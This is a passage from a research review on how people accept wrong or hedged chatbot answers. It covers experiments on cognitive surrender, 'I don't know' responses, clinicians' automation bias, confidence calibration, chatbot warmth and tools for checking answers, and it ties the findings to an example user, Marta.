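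Some evidence suggests that whether a model's explanation is faithful is only loosely related to whether its answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) identifies which earlier steps in a reasoning trace logically support each later step, then measures how much the model's next step also depended on other earlier text. It treats that extra dependence as unfaithful. On mathematical and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness that affected the answer was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but its relation to correctness was weak or inconsistent. A warning label based on this measure would therefore be a poor guide to which answers to reject.

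### A measure for convincing but unfaithful explanations

*Catch Me If You Can* proposes an automatic way to flag explanations that are highly plausible but unfaithful. It scores both properties from 1 to 5. Plausibility rises with the length of the explanation, its use of words such as "first" and "second", its reuse of terms from the question, and the overlap between neighbouring sentences. Faithfulness starts at 1 and gains a point for each of four features:

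- the explanation repeats at least 30% of the question's keywords;
- it contains the answer;
- its consecutive steps share enough words;
- it uses a connecting word such as "because" or "therefore".

The measure flags an explanation that scores at least 4 for plausibility and at most 2 for faithfulness. It flagged 0.5% of 999 explanations from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

That low rate is weak evidence about the model, because the faithfulness score does not depend on what caused the answer. An explanation scores higher if it stays on topic and is coherent, which also makes it more plausible. The score reportedly agreed closely with human ratings of 200 explanations, but people who read only the text can rate only how faithful it seems. The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. The abstract gives an accuracy of more than 70%, while a table in the same paper shows that only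 1.1% of answers exactly matched the right answer. Exact matching may reject correct answers that are worded differently, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

Combining faithfulness and plausibility is sound, but it would need a test for faithfulness, such as a planted hint, and readers' ratings for plausibility. Even then, it would suit developers better than users, because it would flag a valid proof that the model hadn't used and pass the faithful explanation based on the refund limit. The current measure would also miss Marta's original explanation, "You have 60 days, because the law protects small businesses from slow post". It contains the answer and the word "because", so it scores at least 3 for faithfulness and isn't flagged.

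## Experiments on how often people accept wrong answers

To count how often people accept wrong answers, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. The simplest way is to decide in advance which questions the AI will get wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial was one person's attempt at one question.

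### Reasoning problems with a rigged chatbot

The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Participants answered seven such questions. They could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

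In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the questions right. Another 238 people had access to a chatbot. They got 71.0% right when it was instructed to give correct answers and 31.5% right when it was instructed to give wrong ones. Both figures include the questions, nearly half of the total, on which people never opened the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, a difference of only 13 percentage points.

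Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. People who happened to get more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident. People who said they trusted AI followed wrong advice more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot made a difference only on the 52.8% of questions where people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). That means it turned a right answer into a wrong one roughly a quarter of the times people consulted it, or about a third of the times they followed wrong advice.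 In the other two-thirds, they would probably have been wrong without it, though perhaps less sure of themselves.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They infer it from people's answers, so someone who worked through the problem carefully but reached the same wrong answer as the chatbot would also count as having surrendered. They also report that, in their pooled analysis, correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the chatbot was right, but this figure is a ratio of odds. In the first experiment, people got a little over twice as many questions right when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

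### Why there are two figures for accepting wrong advice

Accounts of this research give both 79.8% and 73.2% as the share of wrong advice that people accepted. The 79.8% comes from the first experiment alone. The 73.2% pools all three experiments and a small extra online sample, so it includes people who had to answer within 30 seconds and people who received rewards and feedback. The rewarded group accepted wrong advice only 57.9% of the time, which lowered the average. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong advice and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

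Both figures leave out the questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it and followed its answer on about 42% of all the questions it was instructed to get wrong (52.8% × 79.8%). The 79.8% figure describes only answers that people had asked for, so a headline saying that four in five people accept wrong AI answers would be misleading.

### Time limits, rewards and feedback

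The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per question. The third had 450, some of whom earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot when they consulted it.

| Experiment and group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination, in points |
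|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The negative figure suggests that people in a hurry followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but the difference between the two groups in the second experiment was not statistically significant. Time pressure clearly lowered accuracy. Without the chatbot, people got 46.9% right with no time limit and 32.6% with a 30-second limit. Under time pressure, frequent users of the chatbot got 71.3% right when its advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

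Rewards and feedback made people much better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of all advice. Accuracy on questions with wrong advice rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but accuracy on questions without the chatbot rose more, from 42.4% to 64.2%. The drop in accuracy caused by wrong advice therefore grew from about 12 percentage points to about 19, because motivated people got more answers right on their own and so had more to lose by following it.

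Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Nave as saying that a good AI system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong. Rewards and feedback didn't prevent that harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of rewards from that of feedback, because the same people received both. That matters for Marta, who has more at stake than 20 cents but will get no feedback until the city rejects her appeal.

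### Film questions and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but outside the laboratory people can decline to. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. Participants could leave a question blank or say that they didn't know.

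In Experiment 1a, participants could send the question to a live model, Step 3.5 Flash, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Experiment 1b and all later experiments used recorded answers from the same model instead. Participants chose whether to see the model's answer, except in Experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. In Experiments 2 to 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

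Each cell below gives the rate without AI, followed by the rate with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction.

| Experiment and group | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 55% → 89% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 46% → 81% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 40% → 88% |
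| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 32% → 76% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 38% → 92% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 34% → 79% |

Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. With AI, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the unpaid groups and from 37.7 to 73.5 in the paid groups. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI said "I don't know" less often in that experiment than in any other.

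Summaries of this research can easily mix results from different groups of participants. According to the abstract, participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, while their confidence nearly doubled. The accuracy figure comes from the unpaid groups in Experiments 2 to 4, where accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence nearly doubled only in the paid groups of Experiment 2, but in the unpaid groups it rose to about two and a half times its original level. The largest drop in "I don't know" answers, from 44% to 3%, comes from Experiment 1b, which has no figures for accuracy or confidence.

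A flaw in the materials slightly affects the accuracy figures, because two of the 18 recorded answers would have earned credit under the researchers' scoring rules. One called the turtle green, and the other gave the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* a white uniform with blue trim, when "white" was an acceptable answer. Someone who copied every answer could therefore have scored about 11% on average. The unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%, roughly what copying would produce. Marcoccia and colleagues don't report how often a final answer matched the advice, so it is uncertain how often participants accepted wrong answers, but the rate must have been high.

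Under the payment rule, the paid participants with AI would have lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions. Those without AI would have lost 3 to 7 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have lost nothing.

### A prediction that failed

Marcoccia and colleagues had expected payment to make people say "I don't know" more often, and had expected AI to weaken this effect. They preregistered the prediction, which means that they put it on record before collecting the data. It failed in all three experiments. The effect of payment was 3.4 percentage points smaller with AI in Experiment 2, 2.8 points smaller in Experiment 3 and 1.2 points larger in Experiment 4. None of these differences was statistically significant, with p-values of .312, .506 and .784. (A later sentence in the paper gives .274 for Experiment 2, which doesn't match its results section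 or its table.)

These results don't prove that AI and payment act independently. A rough pooling of the three experiments puts the difference between payment's effect with AI and without it at −2 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +2. Payment raised the rate of "I don't know" by only 4 to 9 points among people without AI, so AI could still have removed a good part of that effect. On the odds scale, however, payment had a stronger effect with AI in Experiment 3, which is the opposite of the prediction. It multiplied the odds of saying "I don't know" by about 5 with AI and by about 1.5 without it.

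Payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. In Experiments 3 and 4, it made no measurable difference to people without AI. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, paid participants asked for it less often. In Experiment 3, for instance, they requested it on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 among unpaid participants.

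### Professionals given faulty advice

Doctors have more reason to care about the answer than people answering film questions, and more knowledge to fall back on. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial, tested whether doctors would accept ChatGPT's mistakes. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

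NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT and that the group with faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with correct ones. The training course therefore didn't fully protect the doctors. The trial had no untrained group and no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether wrong suggestions are worse than none.

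Older kinds of AI have produced larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The effect was smaller for very experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

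Two other studies suggest that the benefit of right advice can be just as large. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. According to the review, right AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The "ten times" probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased.

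### Whether deferring to the AI is rational

The main objection to reading these results as a failure of judgement is that it makes sense to follow a usually reliable adviser. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, while a user would get 50 right alone and can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Her best policy is to accept every answer, including the 10 wrong ones. Her wrong-answer acceptance is then 100%, but rejecting answers at random would make her less accurate. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

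Their own data support this more than their emphasis on wrong advice suggests. The chatbot was right on about half of the questions, slightly more than the 45.8% that people got right alone. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot were 5 to 7 points more accurate than people without it in every group except the one with rewards and feedback, where they were about 1 point less accurate.

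But the objection that deferring to the chatbot is rational assumes that users can't tell which answers are wrong, and here they could. It takes a few seconds to see that a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together. When people received rewards and feedback, they caught twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If they had only learned that the chatbot was unreliable, they should have followed right advice less often as well. So most people seem to have accepted advice they could have checked. Deferring may still have been rational for the other groups, because checking takes effort and nobody was paying them to do it. That is a reasonable defense for an unpaid puzzle, but a weaker one when a wrong answer has serious consequences, as with a tax deadline.

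Marcoccia and colleagues say they have ruled this objection out, because people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool when its advice was nearly always wrong. This doesn't follow, because whether a decision is sensible depends on what people knew when they made it. The researchers didn't tell participants which model they were using or that it would be wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly. A participant familiar with such models had some reason to expect a correct answer.

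Paid participants in Experiment 2 won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. Those with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. Those without AI averaged 37.7 and still answered 79% of the questions, which is harder to justify. The people with AI went wrong in believing the advice so firmly, rather than in choosing to answer. The experiments measure well how people respond to a wrong answer, but they can't show that accepting it was unreasonable.

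The radiology experiment is even weaker evidence against the objection, since the readers had learned to trust the system from its first 10 suggestions. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors could catch errors by comparing each suggestion with the details of the case. But they had good reason to think that ChatGPT usually gets such cases right, and we can't tell from a lower average score whether they accepted its errors carelessly or made a reasonable decision to trust it that turned out badly.

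### People also underuse good advice

A proper test would make the adviser's reliability known and compare people's decisions with the best possible ones. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (*Communications Psychology*). They asked 89 people to judge which way dots were moving on a screen and to say how confident they were. Participants then saw a simulated adviser's judgement and confidence and made a final decision.

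Participants worked with each of seven advisers for 54 rounds and saw the correct answer after each round. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, another was 20 points less accurate, and others differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In the second experiment, the researchers also described the adviser's abilities and the participant's own. For every round, the researchers calculated the best decision that someone with this information could make.

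In the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), people adjusted to the different advisers and became more accurate, but they gave too much weight to their own judgement. They fell especially far short of the best possible performance when they had the best advisers. The paper compares this to admitting that an expert knows more in general but not in the case at hand. Telling people about everyone's abilities didn't solve the problem, so not knowing how good the adviser was can't be the whole cause.

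The situation differed from that in the chatbot experiments, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Zonca and colleagues' participants had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and people tend to defend their own view once they have done that. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people in a similar position rejected most of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before thinking about the question, and many of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had no answer to defend. The dots also came without fluent text or an explanation. So these results show that overreliance isn't a general human tendency, but they don't show that users underuse chatbots.

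There is also evidence that doctors underuse AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after being told that it is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors who ignore good suggestions and accept bad ones need help telling them apart rather than general advice to trust AI less.

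### Doubting, checking and using an answer

People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is easier to improve if we know where it fails. Blanchard and colleagues call doubting an answer scepticism, checking it verification, and using it reliance.

Most of the experiments here measure reliance. Shaw and Nave record whether people submit the chatbot's answer, and the medical studies record the final diagnosis or rating. People's confidence gives some indication of how sceptical they were. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was instructed to give right or wrong answers, so its errors hardly made them doubt. Saying "I don't know" is a stronger sign of scepticism, because the person had doubts and acted on them.

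Verification is the least studied of the three. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people who rejected the advice had looked elsewhere. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, which makes the experiment better controlled but rules out the checking a careful user would do. Their results show how often people accept a wrong answer when they can check it only by thinking. Marta could have checked hers by reading the notice, and we can't predict from these experiments how often someone in her position would do so.

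The distinction also helps explain why warning labels may be a weak safeguard, as a research review covered in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) found. A label saying that AI can make mistakes might make people more sceptical, but it doesn't identify the mistake or make it easier to check.

### Making people stop and think

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested obstacles they called "cognitive forcing functions", such as a checklist or a timer that prevented a quick response. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes the experiment, which involved 200 people recruited online. When the simulated AI was wrong, people who faced these obstacles performed better than people who saw only explanations.

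However, participants disliked the obstacles, and the people who benefited most already enjoyed thinking hard. Shaw and Nave found that such people were less likely to be misled in the first place, so forced reflection may be least helpful to the users who are more easily misled. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the same article, expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate the extra effort but consumers to abandon products that require it.

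Making people pause to reflect can also lead them to reject right answers. Suppose an AI is right 95 times out of 100, and a forced pause reduces the acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60% and of right answers from 93% to 90%. For every 100 answers, people then accept one fewer wrong answer and reject about three more right ones. The pause is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, or if people who reject an answer usually go on to find the right one.

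Some interventions try to slow people down only when there is a reason to. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training. They assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

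The result is promising, and doctors could use the method without waiting at every case. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than one they would also make. If all the models confuse the same two diseases, the traffic light will be green despite the error. The trial also tested the benchmark figures and the traffic light together, so either could account for the improvement.

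According to Communications of the ACM, Buçinca's group has also built a system that asks users questions to estimate how heavily they will rely on the AI, then intervenes more with those who rely on it most. This could spare careful users the delay, if a few questions are enough to identify them.

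## Experiments on confident and fluent wording

The experiments described so far varied whether the advice was right and what people stood to gain, but not how the chatbot phrased it. "Confident" phrasing can mean three things. Stated certainty is how sure the reply claims to be, as in "it is 60 days" or "I think it is 60 days". Fluency is how smoothly the text reads. Conversational manner is how much the exchange resembles a chat with a friendly person. A reply can be fluent and friendly without being certain, as in "Great question, Marta! I'm not sure, but it may be 60 days".

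The studies also measure different reactions: believing an answer, liking the chatbot or acting on what it says.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' estimates. For multiple-choice exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

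In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations it gives by default. As a measure of belief, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's internal confidence.

The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The readers' error was much larger for all three models. In the experiments with GPT-3.5 it was about 0.29, and on exam questions it arose mainly because readers thought the answers more likely to be right than they were. The discrimination gap is the same kind of comparison for AUROC:

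| | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling which of two answers was right. The model had information that would have helped them, but its explanations didn't convey it. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not measurably better at judging the answers.

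The calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions spread roughly evenly across the models' levels of internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who had learned from everyday use that chatbots usually get trivia right would have looked overconfident on this set. The discrimination gap is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because readers could have ranked the answers well without knowing how many were right overall. All three models are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently.

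### Changing the certainty and the length

In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that the models had generated to specification. Each began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and some were short, at 24 to 34 words. Others gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

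Readers believed answers more when they were worded as "somewhat sure" than as "not sure", and more still when they were worded as "sure". For each step, the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording made a difference than if it didn't (a Bayes factor above 100).

Readers also trusted long explanations more than short ones (Bayes factor 25) and short ones more than bare statements (Bayes factor above 100). But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no effect by about four to one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers took length itself as a sign of quality.

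Both AUROC figures are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 in the first experiment. The comparison is loose because the readers were different people, but a drop would be expected because the researchers assigned the certainty of the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. Readers who took the wording seriously were relying on a cue unrelated to correctness.

The researchers also examined whether people would do better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. No participant used such a chatbot, so the researchers simulated one by keeping only the ratings where the wording suited the model's confidence, for example "not sure" where internal confidence was low. In these ratings, both gaps were smaller for all three models. The researchers optimized the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence, which could exaggerate the improvement, but they report that the exact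 settings made little difference.

The simulation may also underestimate how much honest hedging could help. These readers saw many hedges on right answers, so they had no reason to treat hedges as informative. If a chatbot hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong, its users might learn to pay attention to the hedges.

Matched wording helped readers judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, readers also chose an option themselves, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Readers could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. A warning would be more useful to Marta, who can check the answer against the notice in her drawer.

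### Hedges when people can look elsewhere

A 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the group that audited hallucination research) tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." on people answering medical questions, who could consult other sources. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarizes the results. People with access to the AI sought outside confirmation less often and tended to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with AI were still less accurate overall than people without it. The study measured what people did as well as what they believed, but it relied on them to report whether they had consulted other sources.

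A small experiment at Aalborg University suggests that people react to a chatbot's confidence in different ways. Its 24 participants generally found confident answers more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded confident. But some became suspicious when it sounded too certain, especially if it couldn't support its claims, and some thought it more honest when it admitted doubt. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are.

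These mixed reactions matter to developers, who may worry that hedging will drive users away. If some users take an admission of doubt as a sign of honesty, they could believe a particular answer less without losing trust in the chatbot as a whole. An experiment to test this would have to measure belief in the answer separately from trust in the chatbot.

### The cost of hedging

A hedge can make people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and users accept 80% of unhedged answers and 50% of hedged ones. The table compares three ways of hedging.

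| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 128 | 32 | 20% |
| Hedges on a random half of the answers | 104 | 26 | 20% |
| Hedges on 30 wrong and 40 right answers | 116 | 23 | 17% |

Random hedging keeps users from accepting six wrong answers and 24 right ones, and the answers they still accept are as likely to be wrong as before. The same would happen if a chatbot added "I may be mistaken" to everything. Such hedges don't help users tell which answers to doubt, and users who notice this have good reason to ignore them.

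In the last row, the hedges track accuracy about as well as the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured, with an AUROC of 0.75. Compared with no hedging, users accept nine fewer wrong answers but also 12 fewer right ones. As with forced pauses, whether this helps overall depends partly on whether users check the answers they reject.

Withholding doubtful answers altogether has a greater drawback, because it also removes many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose confidence is well calibrated but distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only imperfectly. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to discard more than half of its right answers. The paper also calls this problem a "discriminative gap", but means that the model itself can't reliably separate its wrong answers from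 its right ones. Steyvers and colleagues use the term for information that the model has but that doesn't reach the reader, and better wording can close only that gap.

Unlike a refusal, a hedged answer gives the user something to check. Hedging is therefore a reasonable compromise between stating every guess as fact and refusing every doubtful question, provided that the AI hedges mostly when it is wrong.

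### Fluent errors

Evidence on fluency alone is more limited. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, an overview of the university's research, reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. Ratings can't show whether users would have acted on the errors.

The comparison also changes both accuracy and fluency at once. Users may have disliked the errors and liked the fluency equally strongly, so that the two effects cancelled out. Or they may have missed the errors and been unaffected by the fluency. Either would be worrying, but only the first would mean that fluent prose makes errors more acceptable. Comparing eloquent and curt versions of the same wrong answer would distinguish between these explanations.

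People whose job is to look for errors can overlook them too. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several anonymized chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators often confused different criteria, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

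That pattern fits the idea that fluency hides errors, but the study didn't test that idea directly. The tasks and rating forms both changed each round, and the study didn't randomly assign fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer. Harder material or evaluators' tiredness could explain some of the decline. Because evaluators gave judgements and didn't make decisions with consequences, the study measured only what they believed.

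### Friendly chatbots

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned 199 people to a warm or a neutral chatbot, both running on GPT-4.1. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests, animals and internet law. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically and was wrong on three of the six. The warm version added emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue the conversation to the neutral answer. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions or search the web.

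The only action measured was choosing an option after reading the chatbot's answer. The odds ratios below are calculated from the published estimates, with the neutral chatbot as the baseline.

| | Odds ratio for the warm chatbot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.9 | 0.97 to 3.8 |
| Choosing the right option after a wrong answer | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

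If someone had a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, the first ratio implies a chance of about 67% with the warm one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimate for right answers is nearly the same and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth seems to have made people more likely to accept any answer the chatbot gave, and there is no sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its effect on agreement across all answers wasn't significant either (p = .077).

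More agreement with wrong answers should usually lower accuracy, though not always, because some people who reject the chatbot's wrong answer pick another wrong option. The estimate in the third row is a drop in accuracy, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest improvement. The researchers also excluded people who matched the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also have removed some of those who trusted the chatbot most.

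*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a prepared set, received a wrong answer, and rated its credibility. Some answers were absurd, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

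Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes an experiment with two versions of a chatbot. The more conversational one remembered details, made small talk and displayed its replies gradually, as if typing, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. People found the wrong information more credible when it came from the conversational version. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens the "negative machine heuristic", their term for the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

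The experiment measured belief, and McVerry gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The ginger claim could have become slightly more credible while nearly everyone still disbelieved it. The experiment also can't show which part of the conversation mattered, since memory, small talk and gradual typing all changed together. And because every answer was wrong, it can't show whether the conversational version would have made right answers more credible by the same amount, as warmth seems to have done in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

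Friendliness doesn't always have this effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's errors when it was polite. Politeness doesn't require warmth or small talk, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that different human-like qualities may affect trust differently.

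### Tools for checking the answer

Liao and Sundar also varied the help people got with checking answers. One group got none, and another saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth had to click it to continue. McVerry reports that the icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. About half of those who had a choice clicked it.

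People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the drop in their trust may not be entirely due to the tool. The group that had to click doesn't have this problem, so the fairest test would compare everyone in that group with everyone who had no tool. Because all the answers were wrong, the results also can't show whether checking helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or made them suspicious of every answer. A real tool would have to find the right evidence itself and would sometimes fail.

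An optional tool helps only the people who use it. If it stopped everyone who clicked on it from accepting errors, but half of users never clicked, it would prevent at most half of the accepted errors, and fewer if the people who clicked were those who already had doubts.

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which websites people visited, rather than relying on participants' memory. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less. Neither the correctness of the answer nor the chatbot's warmth made a measurable difference to whether people checked. Participants were more likely to check when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot, but that judgement also led them to reject right answers.

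Participants who visited more ordinary websites weren't more accurate, but those who visited other AI tools were. This is weak evidence that asking a second chatbot is better than searching the web, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to either. Searching was also unusually difficult, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with conflicting sources and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who searched could easily find the same mistake and take it for confirmation.

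Searching can backfire outside this experiment too. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, also cited in *The Decision to Verify*, searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. The source has to be able to settle the question. Marta can settle hers by checking her notice, but not by reading a forum where other business owners repeat the 60-day limit, however many of them do.

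### Whether wording and explanation reinforce each other

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an explanation increases belief more when the wording is certain than when it is hedged. It varied certainty and explanation length independently, and its shortest replies contained no explanation.

The main results treat certainty and length separately, so they don't show whether the two interact. The ratings are public, so others can calculate the interaction. They would need to use only the ratings of wrong answers, because the reported averages combine right and wrong ones, and the result would apply only to belief.

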